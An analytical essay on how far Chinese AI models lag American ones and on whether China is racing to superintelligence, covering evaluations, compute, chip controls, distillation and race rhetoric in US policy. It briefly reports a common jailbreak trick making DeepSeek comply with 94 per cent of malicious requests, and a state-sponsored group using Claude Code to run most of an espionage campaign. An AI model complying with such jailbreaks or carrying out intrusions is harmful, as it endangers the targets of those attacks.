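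DeepSeek's claim to have matched American models was true of models that were a few months old. DeepSeek compared V3 with GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and a slightly later version of V3 scores a little above both on Epoch AI's index. But by then OpenAI had released o1, its first full reasoning model, which scores 142.7 on the index, compared with 139.3 for DeepSeek's R1.

In September 2025 the US government's AI testing centre, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), published its own evaluation, which compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 tests. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reported that the best American model won on almost every test and solved over 20 per cent more tasks in software engineering and hacking. One American model cost 35 per cent less to use, on average, for similar performance. When testers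 used a common trick for getting round safeguards, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94 per cent of openly malicious requests, compared with 8 per cent for the American models. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the report showed DeepSeek "trailing far behind".

None of this refutes the January claim. The American models included GPT-5, which came out more than six months after R1, and the cost comparison was about using the models, not training them. The evaluation did give a fair picture of where DeepSeek stood in September. Its results fit with METR's finding that DeepSeek's mid-2025 models could work independently about as well as the leading models of late 2024. The price finding no longer held by the following spring, when CAISI found DeepSeek's newest model cheaper than its nearest American equivalent on five of seven tests.

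### Running the rival's model on unseen tests

Many Chinese companies publish their models' weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, so a foreign government can run the models on its own machines without asking anyone. CAISI (2026) did this with DeepSeek V4 Pro in April. On the tests that DeepSeek chose to report, V4 looked about as capable as two-month-old American models. On CAISI's tests, which included some unpublished ones, it matched GPT-5, which was then eight months old.

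On two public tests, one of software repair and one of science questions, DeepSeek's V4 scored seven and six percentage points below OpenAI's GPT-5.5. On two tests whose questions are not public, it scored 34 and 33 points below. DeepSeek may have trained V4 on material close to the public questions, deliberately or not. Or the private tests may demand skills in which V4 is weaker. The public science test could have missed such a weakness, since both models scored near the top. Both explanations are consistent with the scores.

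CAISI combines the results using item response theory, a method from school examinations. Each model has an ability *θ* and each task a difficulty *δ*, and the chance that the model solves the task is σ(*θ* − *δ*), where σ is a function that turns any number into a probability. GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 points and V4 scored 800. The odds of success rise tenfold every 400 points, so GPT-5.5 would solve about 93 per cent of the tasks that V4 solves half the time. The margin of error is 28 points for each model, so the choice of tests affects the result far more than chance does.

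CAISI chose its tests before it saw the results, so it could not drop the ones on which Chinese models did well. It could still have chosen tests that favour American models. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* warns that CAISI probably has a political agenda, and contrasts the widening gap CAISI reports with independent measurements in which the gap stays about the same.

The lag also depends on the skill. On 16 July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot announced Kimi K3, which beat Anthropic's and OpenAI's best public models at building the visible parts of websites. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) appeared the next day. A week later, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reported that on ExploitBench, K3 never turned any of the 41 known flaws into an attack that could run any code the attacker wanted, while the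 best American models did so for 20 on average. In a simulated attack on a company network, K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average, and the American models reached step 28.5. K3 did complete the whole attack once in ten attempts. That is no longer exceptional, but it does make K3 dangerous to a weakly defended network.

A developer can make its model look stronger by training it for the test, or hide its progress by publishing an inferior model and keeping the better one. No test of the published weights would reveal the better model. Testers can also underestimate a model by accident, because they run it with a limited budget and tools that may not suit it. A test of released weights therefore gives a lower bound on what the country can do.

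### Turning scores into months

An analyst can express a gap in months by finding when the leader first reached the follower's score and counting the time until the follower reached it. This calendar lag is less exact than it sounds because companies release models only every few weeks or months.

R1 shows how hard it is to measure a single model's lag. On Epoch AI's index, it falls between OpenAI's o1-mini, released in September 2024, and o1, released that December. R1 came out four months after o1-mini and one month after o1, so its lag depends on which model it is compared with. Interpolating linearly between their scores gives just under three months. R1's score is also uncertain, with a range of 136.9 to 141.2. Epoch AI found that the leading models gained 14 points a year after September 2024, so that range covers almost four months of progress. The error in measuring a single model's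 lag can therefore be about as large as the lag itself, and averages over many models are more reliable.

The estimated gap also depends on the choice of index. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (2026) estimates that Kimi K3 was 1.2 to 1.6 months behind the US frontier on an index from the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis, but 4.4 to 5.3 months behind on a preliminary version of Epoch AI's index. More than half of the Artificial Analysis index consists of short coding problems and tasks for agents, which K3 does well and any company can train for directly. On FrontierMath, a test of difficult mathematics, K3 still scored below an American model released seven months earlier.

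A lag measured in months also shrinks when the leader speeds up, even if the follower gets no closer in ability. Edwards and Emberson (2026), in *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months*, estimate that the best models with public weights have trailed the best without them by an average of 8 points since January 2026. At 14 points a year, the leaders would have needed almost seven months to gain those 8 points. The measured lag was only four months, which suggests that the leaders had been improving faster than that.

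Newspapers often give the gap as a percentage, which is a worse measure because it depends on where the scale starts. *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) cites Bloomberg Intelligence, which put the gap at 9 per cent a month earlier. Business Today's *China narrows AI gap with US to near zero* (2026) cites Stanford University's AI Index for a gap of 2.7 per cent that March, and China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) gives about 3 per cent in October. Epoch AI's index sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. On that scale, the 8-point gap is about 5 per cent of the leading score of 158. If every score were 100 points lower, the same gap would be 14 per cent, though the models would be no different.

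None of these methods measures the catch-up time, which matters most to a leader thinking of stopping. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* comes closest. It projects that Chinese models will reach the estimated score of Claude Mythos Preview in March 2027, 11 months after Anthropic announced it, with a likely range of about nine to 14 months. But the projection extends a trend from years when Chinese companies could study a steady supply of new American models. If that supply stopped, they might take longer.

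### Counting computation, chips and buildings

Analysts who cannot test a model can still estimate how much computation it took to train. The rule of thumb that supported DeepSeek's figure works for any model whose size and training data are known. As a result, outsiders know more about the computation used to train Chinese models than American ones. Epoch AI labels its estimates for DeepSeek's V3 and R1 "confident" and its estimate for GPT-5 "speculative". It gives no estimate for most of Anthropic's and Google's models.

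The estimate covers a training run, not the research before it, and a company could understate how much data it used to hide how much hardware it has. The estimate also doesn't measure how good the model is. Epoch AI's speculative figure for the computation used to train Grok 4, from the American company xAI, is about 120 times its estimate for Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking, yet the Chinese model came out four months later and scored only 2.4 points lower. Even if the figure for Grok is several times too high, anyone who judged progress by computation alone would have badly underrated Moonshot.

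Analysts count chips to estimate, more broadly, how much a country could do if it tried. For China, they add up the advanced chips it makes, buys legally, smuggles and rents abroad. Legal sales are the easiest to count because American exporters need permission. An official told Congress in July 2026 that very few of the permitted chips had gone to China, according to The Washington Post's *As China advances in AI, Trump faces a new test*. Chinese factories do not have to publish how many usable chips they produce. Smugglers hide their sales, so analysts have to work from the cases that investigators catch. Rented chips never enter China. Leaving them out would understate China's capacity, while assigning every chip in a foreign data centre to its Chinese customers would overstate it.

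A low total of computing power does not rule out one excellent model, since American companies have spent only a fraction of theirs on training their best models. ChinaTalk's *Chinese AI Will Match America's* compares chips to production lines. A factory with few lines can still build a flagship product, but not many copies of it. Moonshot seems to have hit this limit days after it announced K3, when it stopped accepting new subscribers to save capacity for existing ones. In a race to automate AI research, the number of copies a company can run could matter as much as the model's score, because a million copies of an AI researcher will get further than ten thousand.

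Satellites can spot large data centres, which need land, power lines and cooling equipment. A site's electricity supply limits how many chips it can run. If a site can draw 100 megawatts and each chip, with its share of cooling and networking, needs 1.4 kilowatts, the site could run about 71,000 chips. At 2 kilowatts each, it could run only 50,000, so an analyst has to guess the type of chip to estimate the number. The analyst also can't tell from a photograph whether the halls are full, who rents them, or whether the chips are training a model or running one for customers. This makes data centres harder to interpret than the Soviet missile sites that American satellites photographed in the early 1960s, since a missile could hardly have had a peaceful use.

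This method misses small projects. On the same assumption, the 2,048 chips that trained V3, the model that alarmed the markets, would have needed about 3 megawatts. An ordinary data centre could supply that with a small part of its capacity, so satellite images would not have revealed the project.

### How much of China's progress depends on America

A pause by the United States alone has the best chance of working in models where the follower copies a lot from the leader. There is good evidence that Chinese companies copy, but nobody has established how much copying helps them.

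Some of the evidence for distillation comes from the models' behaviour. Arbel and Tokson note that V3 repeatedly called itself ChatGPT and reproduced GPT-4's jokes. That fits distillation, but V3 could also have learned this from the many ChatGPT conversations posted online, and a company that distilled on purpose could filter the name out. Records of use are better evidence. Anthropic traced more than 16 million exchanges, through roughly 24,000 fraudulent accounts, to campaigns by DeepSeek, Moonshot and a third Chinese company, MiniMax. In July 2026 the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's model, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. Anthropic competes with these companies and favours tighter controls on them, so it has an interest in the accusation. Its records also don't measure how much the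 exchanges improved the companies' models.

The Decoder sees K3's weak hacking results as support for the charge of copying. A company that copies a model can learn only from the answers it gets, and American companies block many requests for help with hacking. But Moonshot may just have cared less about hacking than about websites. None of the 35 tests on which it reported K3's scores covered hacking.

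Followers can also learn without copying a leader's answers. OpenAI kept quiet about how o1 worked when it released an early version in September 2024, but the release showed that reasoning models were worth building, and DeepSeek's R1 followed four months later. Interconnects' *Kimi K3* credits DeepSeek with moving to reasoning models faster than many American companies did, and Moonshot with good work across data, algorithms and design. Knowledge has also moved in the other direction, with Meta reportedly setting up teams to reverse-engineer DeepSeek's methods.

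*America First*, an essay on pacing, argues that if Chinese companies mostly follow American ones, slowing American models might slow AI development worldwide without a treaty. The essay admits that its evidence is thin and proposes measuring what share of each foreign release depends on public American models. A high share would weaken the disarmament argument more than any promise from Beijing would.

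The evidence about chips is more direct. DeepSeek's chief executive once said that the bans on advanced chips were the company's problem and that money never had been. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) cites unnamed sources who say that Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double, to a year or more, if the American restrictions of November 2026 cut off its access to chips in overseas data centres entirely. If each release still brought the same improvement, Moonshot would advance at half its old speed. Its lag would then grow by about six months every year, assuming it had been keeping pace with the Americans.

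Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, says Chinese models may fall up to nine months behind and blames both the export controls and a crackdown on distillation. Because the two measures arrived together, a slowdown in 2027 would not show which one caused it. That year would still be the best test so far of how fast Chinese companies can move on their own. If they kept up despite both measures, the case for slowing down unilaterally would be much weaker.

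### The models that outsiders cannot test

All the published estimates of the lag compare models that outsiders can use, but the leading companies have better models that outsiders can't use. Anthropic's staff had access to Mythos Preview from 24 February 2026, 15 weeks before ordinary customers got a model of the same class. A lag calculated that spring from public releases missed most of what Anthropic could do.

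Estimates of the gap depend heavily on which models are counted. In April a forum commenter argued in *It seems to me that the gap between US and Chinese models* that a new Chinese model had matched an American one less than two months old, but that the true gap was about six months if Mythos was counted. The comparison assumed that Moonshot released its model within a couple of weeks of finishing it. That is plausible for a young company that needs attention, but outsiders cannot check it. They also cannot rule out that a Chinese company or government laboratory has a better model it has not released. Alibaba, for instance, offered Qwen3-Max only through its own servers, so it could have kept its strongest version for itself.

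If American companies hold their models back for longer than Chinese companies do, the gap between the two countries' released models is smaller than the gap between the best models they have. That was probably the case in July, when *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* suggested that the leading American companies were withholding their most capable models because of hacking and weapons risks. OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra less than two months after K3.

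When a company delays a release for safety, its rivals look closer, even though the company is no less capable than before. Journalists then report that China has caught up, and politicians cite those reports to argue that any delay is too risky.

Chinese officials have a harder time measuring American progress than American officials have measuring China's. American officials downloaded DeepSeek V4 and tested it for as long as they liked, while Chinese officials can use the best released American models only with safeguards on, through accounts that the companies can close. They have no access to the models that American companies use only internally. If they assume those models are far more capable, American secrecy gives them a reason to hurry.

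### How far behind China is

The newest careful estimates put China about four to eight months behind. The table leaves out percentages and covers only publicly available models.

| Source | Models compared | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Chinese and American models from 2023 to December 2025 | 7 months on average, between 4 and 14 |
| CAISI, May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro, partly on private tests | About 8 months |
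| Edwards and Emberson, May 2026 | Best models with public weights, from any country | 4 months on average |
| AI Security Institute, as reported by The Decoder | Models with public weights | 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 in early 2025 |
| *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, July 2026 | Kimi K3 on two indexes | 1.2 to 1.6 months, or 4.4 to 5.3 |

Others rely on judgement. Kyle Chan told a committee of the US House of Representatives in April 2026 that Chinese models lagged by "several months or more". *On Kimi K3*, a post on LessWrong, puts K3 at least four months behind, and most likely six. At the low end, Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute said that China had caught up. Flanders-China's *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S* interprets this as a gap of a couple of weeks.

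The low figures depend on K3 and on tests of coding and everyday usefulness, while the high ones give more weight to private tests and hacking. Someone worried about losing customers can reasonably use the low figures. The high ones are more relevant to the disarmament argument, because the fear there is that a rival will gain power over other countries, and hacking is the closest thing to such power that anyone has measured. Even an eight-month lead, though several times longer than the seven weeks between OpenAI's cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra and the launch of its replacement, would run out during a one-year halt unless Chinese companies slowed down once they had less to copy.

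The estimates are also based on particular companies, and the leading Chinese company keeps changing. DeepSeek led in early 2025 and Moonshot in July 2026. In between, Zhipu briefly topped a ranking for coding agents. Gul describes a changing group of dozens of Chinese companies. An intelligence service that watched only the current leader would have missed both DeepSeek and Moonshot before they became famous.

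### Checks that need the rival's consent

Most of the uncertainty would disappear if both countries disclosed how many AI chips they had and how they used them. Each could declare its large data centres and the number of chips in them, and inspectors could count the chips. Companies could also declare their training runs. Inspectors could then compare the declared uses with the chips' capacity, and rerun randomly chosen pieces of the training to see whether they gave the recorded results.

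Such accounts would catch large secret runs much more easily than small ones. A site with 100,000 chips like DeepSeek's provides 72 million chip-hours in a 30-day month. Training V3 again would use less than 4 per cent of them, so a small error in the accounts could hide it. If Epoch AI's speculative estimate for GPT-5 is right, training a model on that scale would take 20 times as much computation, or more than three quarters of the month's total, and the operator would struggle to explain the missing hours. As algorithms improve, secret runs will become harder to detect because a smaller run will be enough to reach the same ability. Inspectors also can't count chips at sites they don't know about.

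In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020), the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue that an agreement needs enough transparency to assure each side that the other is complying, but that the same transparency can threaten the security of the side being inspected. They trace this trade-off through the great powers' competition between the world wars, the Cold War, and Iraq's weapons programmes after the Gulf War. A state that refuses inspection may therefore intend to cheat, or it may intend to comply but fear what the inspectors would learn.

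The United States and China would have different reasons to fear AI inspections. The United States has more to lose from leaked methods, since an inspector who understood a training run well enough to verify it might also learn how to copy it. China would reveal how few chips it had and which sites were worth attacking. Inspectors could protect the details by publishing only a verdict, as METR partly does, but neither government is likely to trust an inspector from the other country.

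Katzke and Futerman are more optimistic, arguing that verification has worked when inspectors could easily tell a weapons programme from civilian activity and when the programme was separate from the rest of the economy. They expect a project to build superintelligence to meet both conditions. Frontier AI today does not meet them, though a secret government laboratory might. The largest technology companies train their models on the same kinds of chips, and often in the same data centres, that serve their paying customers. To verify the freeze that Amodei wants, inspectors would have to examine the commercial business of those companies in both countries.

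## The belief that China is racing to superintelligence

Many American officials believe that China is racing the United States to artificial general intelligence (AGI) or superintelligence, and that whichever country gets there first will dominate the other. Inspectors could not confirm China's aims by counting its chips, because a count would show what Chinese companies could build but not what their government wants them to build. A shared belief that a rival is racing for the same goal is a race belief, whether or not the rival is racing. It can change American policy even if it is wrong, so China's aims and the effects of the belief are separate questions.

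Everyone agrees that the United States and China compete over AI, but not on whether China is racing to superintelligence. China may instead want better factories, weapons and exports year after year, in which case it can survive coming second. If it is racing to superintelligence, it expects a single invention to settle the contest.

### Beijing's plans and money

American fear of losing an AI race to China dates from 2017, according to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*. That year China's State Council published a national plan to make China a world leader in AI by 2030. A country can lead in AI without building superintelligence, by selling more AI or using it better. The plan also appeared five years before ChatGPT, when few officials in Washington or Beijing were thinking about general intelligence.

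Beijing's fullest account of its strategy is now the AI Plus initiative of August 2025, which does not mention AGI or superintelligence. The initiative aims to spread AI industry by industry, much as a 2015 plan did with the internet, and its most urgent purposes are economic growth and coping with demographic change. China's top economic planning body has compared AI to the steam engine, electricity and the internet. In the five-year plan of March 2026, Beijing goes slightly further and promises to "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence", but does not commit to a crash programme. The Chinese term for AGI is also closer to "general-purpose AI", with less suggestion of a threshold that changes everything.

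The Chinese government has announced an investment of 1 trillion yuan (about $140 billion) in AI and robotics, according to *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025). OpenAI and its partners announced $500 billion for a single American project, Stargate, in January 2025, though Dodge and Hochberg point out that they have spent it much more slowly than they promised. The Chinese AI company Zhipu has raised about $2 billion in total, while Microsoft alone has put $13 billion into OpenAI. Dollar comparisons understate the Chinese effort somewhat, because engineers and construction cost less in China, but not by enough to close gaps this large.

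How Beijing handles chips is better evidence of whether China is racing to superintelligence than how much it spends. A country short of advanced chips that wanted superintelligence first would have good reason to pool them in one project, but Transformer reports no concerted attempt to do so. Beijing has also discouraged purchases of American chips. In 2025 it summoned Nvidia to explain an alleged security weakness, which the company denied, and the University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2025) expected bans on government purchases to follow. Washington later agreed to sell China a stronger chip, the H200, but a commenter on the forum post *China won't win the AI race* said Beijing was turning it down. The comment is a weak source, but it is consistent with an official's statement to Congress in July 2026 that very few of the permitted chips had reached China.

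A government that expected superintelligence within a few years would take every chip it could get. Beijing has behaved more like a government that expects decades of industrial competition and protects its own chipmakers, even if that slows its AI companies for a while. Even so, Chinese companies want American chips enough to smuggle them in and to rent access to them abroad.

Rendall and colleagues add that AI development does not yet involve the level of secrecy and control over technology that accompanied the nuclear arms race. The leading Chinese companies have published the weights of many of their best models. A state that believed those models were steps towards a decisive weapon would be unlikely to let its companies publish them.

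### What Chinese companies say they want

Alibaba is the clearest example of a Chinese company that says it is pursuing superintelligence. In September 2025 its chief executive, Eddie Wu, told the company's annual conference that AGI was only a beginning and that the final goal was superintelligence. He described three stages in which AI first learns from people, then acts for them, and finally improves itself. Alibaba had already promised to spend 380 billion yuan (about $53 billion) on AI and computing over three years, and Wu said it would spend more. The heads of DeepSeek and Zhipu have also said they want to build AGI.

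Alibaba rents out computing power, so Wu had a commercial reason to predict that the world would need a great deal of it. Most American executives who make such predictions have a similar incentive, so anyone who discounts his prediction for that reason should discount theirs too. America's pursuit of superintelligence began in private companies, and the government followed. If the ambitions of OpenAI and Anthropic are enough to put the United States in a race, those of Alibaba and DeepSeek are some evidence that China is in one.

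Opinion in China about how to reach AGI is more divided than in Silicon Valley, where most people expect to get there by adding computing power to language models. Zhu Songchun, who leads a Beijing institute for general AI, and Andrew Yao, China's only winner of the Turing Award, argue that true AGI must be able to act in the physical world. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, explains the difference by saying that Chinese companies have fewer advanced chips and less capital, so betting everything on scale would make little sense for them.

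Ng's explanation makes China's modest plans less reassuring. If Chinese companies aim lower because they lack chips, they might become more ambitious once they have them.

### The case that China is racing anyway

Governments don't publish their most important weapons programmes. The Manhattan Project did not appear in any American economic plan, and Beijing knows that foreigners read its policy documents. It also appears to treat AI as a strategic secret. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* cites reports that Chinese AI leaders have been warned to avoid travelling to the United States, where they might be pressured to reveal confidential information or detained as bargaining chips.

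Dodge and Hochberg judge China by its conduct and conclude that Beijing talks about cooperation to gain an advantage. In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organisation. But that November, Anthropic disclosed that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used its coding tool, Claude Code, for an espionage campaign against about thirty targets. The tool did 80 to 90 per cent of the work by itself, and about four of the intrusions succeeded.

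China may also reach superintelligence soon after the Americans without aiming for it. In a piece from the Lowy Institute, the writer Dan Wang thinks Chinese companies are probably well placed to follow closely if American ones succeed, and doubts that being first would bring a decisive advantage. *The Great AI Game*, from the Austrian foreign-policy institute oiip, disagrees and calls the contest between the two countries "genuinely first-past-the-post". If that is right, Beijing will have to race once it reaches the same conclusion, whatever its current plans.

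These are good reasons not to be complacent, but they are mostly about what China could do or might come to want. The espionage is evidence of hostility, but it is weak evidence of a race, because states spied on one another long before anyone thought of superintelligence. The public record fits a government that wants AI mainly for its economy, army and independence, and a few companies that want AGI but have far less money and computing power than their American rivals. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge researcher who has studied race rhetoric since 2017, titled an article *China isn’t racing to artificial general intelligence — but U.S. companies are*. That is probably right about the Chinese government but too simple about Chinese companies, since a few of them do want AGI.

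### From the 2021 commission to "Winning the Race"

American companies were using the race with China as an argument before the government had a policy on it. In 2017, according to a New Yorker report that Transformer cites, Sam Altman warned American intelligence officials of a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" and said OpenAI would need billions of dollars of public money to keep up. One official decided it was a sales pitch. In 2018, Mark Zuckerberg warned the Senate that restricting facial recognition would mean falling behind Chinese competitors.

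The National Security Commission on AI gave the idea official standing in 2021. Its chairman was Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, and many of its members came from the industry. The commission wrote that "China's plans, resources and progress should concern all Americans". It recommended five times as much Pentagon spending on AI, more federal research money, and tighter export controls on chipmaking machines.

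In October 2022 the Biden administration restricted China's access to advanced chips and the machines that make them. It is hard to say how much fear of a race to AGI drove this decision. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* traces the controls to two ideas. Some AI safety researchers had proposed restricting computing power to prevent anyone from misusing advanced AI, and during 2021 and 2022 the worry narrowed to China. The national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, and others had also become interested in technologies for which a rival depends on a few suppliers. The government publicly justified the controls on largely military grounds, including the use of such chips in supercomputers that model weapons. All of this makes sense for a country that only wants to stay ahead of a military rival.

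The stronger belief spread after ChatGPT appeared a month later. Officials came to think that AGI might arrive soon and suddenly, and that whoever had it first would have a lasting advantage. By January 2025, Axios reporters found that every background conversation with Biden's senior staff "came back to China". A commission that advises Congress had just called for a programme like the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI. Even so, Katzke and Futerman judged that the idea of racing to superintelligence had not yet had much effect on military or industrial policy. Most people in Washington still wanted a general technological lead.

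Donald Trump took office on 20 January 2025, the day DeepSeek released R1, and cancelled Biden's executive order on AI, which had required companies to report basic safety information. R1 can't have caused the decision, because the Republican Party had promised to repeal the order in its platform six months earlier. But David Sacks, the president's AI adviser, soon said that R1 proved Trump right, because the order had "hamstrung American AI companies without asking whether China would do the same".

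In July 2025 the White House published its AI Action Plan, titled "Winning the Race". The first line describes the United States as "in a race to achieve global dominance" in AI. Dodge and Hochberg, who want a tougher policy, counted two references to China in the plan. OpenAI had mentioned China more than thirty times in its earlier comments on the plan, and gave beating China as a reason to build data centres faster, buy more AI for the government and loosen copyright law.

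Some officials go further and argue that the race makes slowing down dangerous. Vice President JD Vance warned that if America paused for safety, Americans might find themselves "enslaved" to AI mediated by the People's Republic of China. Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, ordered the armed forces to build AI into many of their systems and argued that moving too slowly was more dangerous than "imperfect alignment". Arbel and Tokson quote both remarks as examples of how the idea of a race undermines safety, and Hegseth's is a clear example.

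### The campaign against state laws

Opponents of state AI laws have cited the race with China, even though most of these laws have little to do with China. In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required companies to test their most powerful models for safety before release. The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website that said the bill would "let China take the lead on AI". Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill, but his main stated reason was that it selected models by their size and cost instead of by how dangerous their uses were.

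The next attempt was national. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on state AI regulation as part of a budget bill. Supporters warned that without the ban, the US could lose the arms race to China (Abiri, 2025, *Mutually Assured Deregulation*). The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban. In December, Trump tried to impose much the same ban by executive order (Dispatches, *AI and Its Discontents*).

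The historian Niall Ferguson argues that the race with China largely explains why the United States has left its companies unregulated, according to The Irish Times' *Why the world must agree to regulate AI* (2026). The history of the ban suggests that belief in a race played a smaller role. It gave lobbyists an argument that both parties respected. But almost every senator had heard that a patchwork of state laws would benefit China, many of them agreed that there was a race, and they still voted the ban down.

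### How China answered

After the chip controls, Beijing worked to depend less on the United States. Huawei and other companies tried to rebuild the whole chip supply chain inside China, and Beijing restricted exports of rare earths and other minerals that foreign manufacturers depend on. When American regulators tightened the rules for Chinese electronics-testing laboratories in April 2026, Beijing protested sharply (Zhang, 2026). Rhodium Group's *The Real Stakes of the AI Race* describes a "snowball effect" in which each American measure leads China to seek new leverage, potentially including in the Taiwan Strait.

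Whether the controls have helped or hurt America depends on the time frame. The Kent Clark Center asked economists whether the controls would substantially raise China's presence in the semiconductor industry over the next ten years. 63 per cent agreed, 33 per cent were uncertain and 4 per cent disagreed, weighted by the economists' confidence in their answers. Pinelopi Goldberg of Yale, a panellist, said her own research had convinced her that past controls had slowed China down. Both can be true, since a country that loses its supplier falls behind at first and then builds its own factories.

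Chinese officials also responded in public. Three days after the Action Plan appeared, Li Qiang presented a plan in Shanghai for international cooperation on AI. The Chinese columnist Ding Gang had already compared American anxiety about China to a drama with endless sequels (Ding (2025), in *What is behind the rise of 'China AI threat' narrative*). These statements serve Chinese interests, just as talk of a race serves American companies. A private remark may be more telling. At a meeting in Shanghai that week, Samm Sacks of the think tank New America heard a Chinese participant complain that the first line of the American plan made it very hard for people in China to argue for safety measures.

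Arbel and Tokson think the belief in a race may be self-fulfilling through a security dilemma, in which each country responds to the other's investment by investing more. So far this has happened much more with chips than with superintelligence. Chinese AI companies were content to buy from Nvidia before 2022, but chip self-sufficiency is now national policy. There is still no visible state programme for AGI. Wu's speech came two months after "Winning the Race", but the timing at most suggests a reaction, since DeepSeek's founders wanted AGI long before that.

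### Whether the belief follows the evidence

Evidence about China's aims doesn't seem to fully explain why Americans say it is racing. If it did, US policy should have changed when the evidence did. The administration banned sales of Nvidia's H20 chip to China in April 2025, was ready to allow the stronger H200 by December, and tightened the rules again in November 2026, but none of these changes followed a discovery about Chinese aims. AI Plus, the most detailed evidence about those aims in years, came out during this period and had no obvious effect on chip policy.

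Business interests explain some of the changes better. Phenomenal World (2025) argues that American technology companies had earned as much as they could under the controls and wanted to sell abroad. Nvidia said America wins by "sharing our technologies with the world". David Sacks agreed that it was better for Chinese AI to run on American chips than for China to learn to make its own.

The meaning of winning also changed. Biden's advisers worried about who would reach AGI first. Sriram Krishnan, who advises Trump on AI, called the idea of imminent AGI "a distraction, harmful and now effectively proven wrong", and for Sacks, winning meant that the world ran on American technology. The administration had dropped the goal that made the race so urgent, yet it still called the contest a race and still wanted fewer rules. Biden's officials do better on this test because they paid more attention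 to AGI as models improved, although what they had learned was about AI rather than China.

If opposite reports would each make an official more certain of the same conclusion, the official is not learning from them. Suppose an official is 60 per cent sure that America must abandon its safety rules, and thinks the next report is equally likely to put China close behind or far behind. If "close" would make the official 75 per cent sure, "far" must lower the figure to 45 per cent, because the two possible results have to average 60.

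Something like this happened after R1. Sacks treated DeepSeek's closeness as a reason to drop safety rules. In their 2026 essay, Dodge and Hochberg treat China's weakness in models and hardware as a reason to reject limits, but also use DeepSeek's success to show how urgent the contest is. The habit extends beyond people who want fewer rules. In May 2025 Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, said that people had over-hyped DeepSeek, and that it might be a closer competitor if it had unlimited computing power. Clark's company wanted strict chip controls, and a serious threat from DeepSeek would also have been an argument for them.

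Recommending speed whatever the news is not always a mistake, because it is consistent with believing that America is in a prisoner's dilemma. Dodge and Hochberg could defend themselves this way, since they think the two countries' aims are irreconcilable. But their case would then depend on that judgement, and news about DeepSeek's scores would not strengthen it.

Many of the people who promoted the race also profited from it. The Pentagon's AI budget request rose from about $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024. Alexandr Wang, then head of Scale AI, told a House subcommittee that China was spending three times as much on AI as the United States, and his company won a $249 million defence contract. Palantir, whose chief executive gave similar warnings, won contracts worth up to $10 billion. Leopold Aschenbrenner, who wrote that the free world's survival was at stake, started an investment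 fund that now reportedly manages more than $1.5 billion, much of it in chips, energy and data centres. A political fund backed by Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, raised over $100 million, partly to oppose policies that would help China gain "AI superiority".

Profit doesn't show that any of them was insincere. People invest in what they believe, and a defence company would sell weapons whether the enemy was real or imaginary. The companies' interests also conflict. Nvidia and Anthropic both talk about beating China, but Nvidia wants to sell chips there and Anthropic wants those sales stopped. Nearly all the companies gained a patriotic reason for the government to give them what they already wanted, which helps to explain why the idea of a race survived a change of president and a change in what winning meant.

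The critics' agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because several of them draw on Ó hÉigeartaigh. Transformer's history uses a paper that he, its reporter and others wrote together, and both Rendall and colleagues and *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* quote him for the view that the race is largely an American story. But he is not the only critic. *Reimagining the AI Arms Race* (Harding, Turobov and colleagues, 2026) brings together critics of the arms race metaphor, including the strategist Lawrence Freedman and a former Japanese foreign minister.

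### Race rhetoric and the case for preparing anyway

*An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2018), which predates most of these decisions, distinguished the risks of talking about a race from those of having one. Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh warned that either could encourage developers to neglect safety and make conflict more likely. China had just announced its national plan, companies were competing for a small number of researchers, and they thought the rhetoric partly reflected real changes in strategy. They wanted researchers to find other ways of describing AI development that would encourage cooperation.

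His 2025 follow-up, *The Most Dangerous Fiction*, is blunter. He writes that "a race needs at least two competitors trying to win" and finds the stronger versions of the race story almost only in the West. He also sees a danger in people having different ideas of what is at stake. Some Americans will push for AGI because they expect it to bring lasting dominance over every other country, while others will support the same steps because they see AI as an ordinary but important technology. He asks whether nuclear deterrence would have worked if leaders had held wildly different ideas of what the weapons could do. The comparison also applies to Beijing, where officials who think they are competing over a technology like electricity may not understand why Americans treat AI like a nuclear weapon.

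The best reply is that countries can't wait for proof, because data centres and chip factories take years to build and a government can change its mind quickly. If China's leaders decided tomorrow to race, or had secretly decided last year, a country that had relied on their published plans would find out too late. Amodei seems to have moved towards this view. In 2017 he warned that a race between America and China could "create the perfect storm for safety catastrophes", but he now wants democracies to reach powerful AI first.

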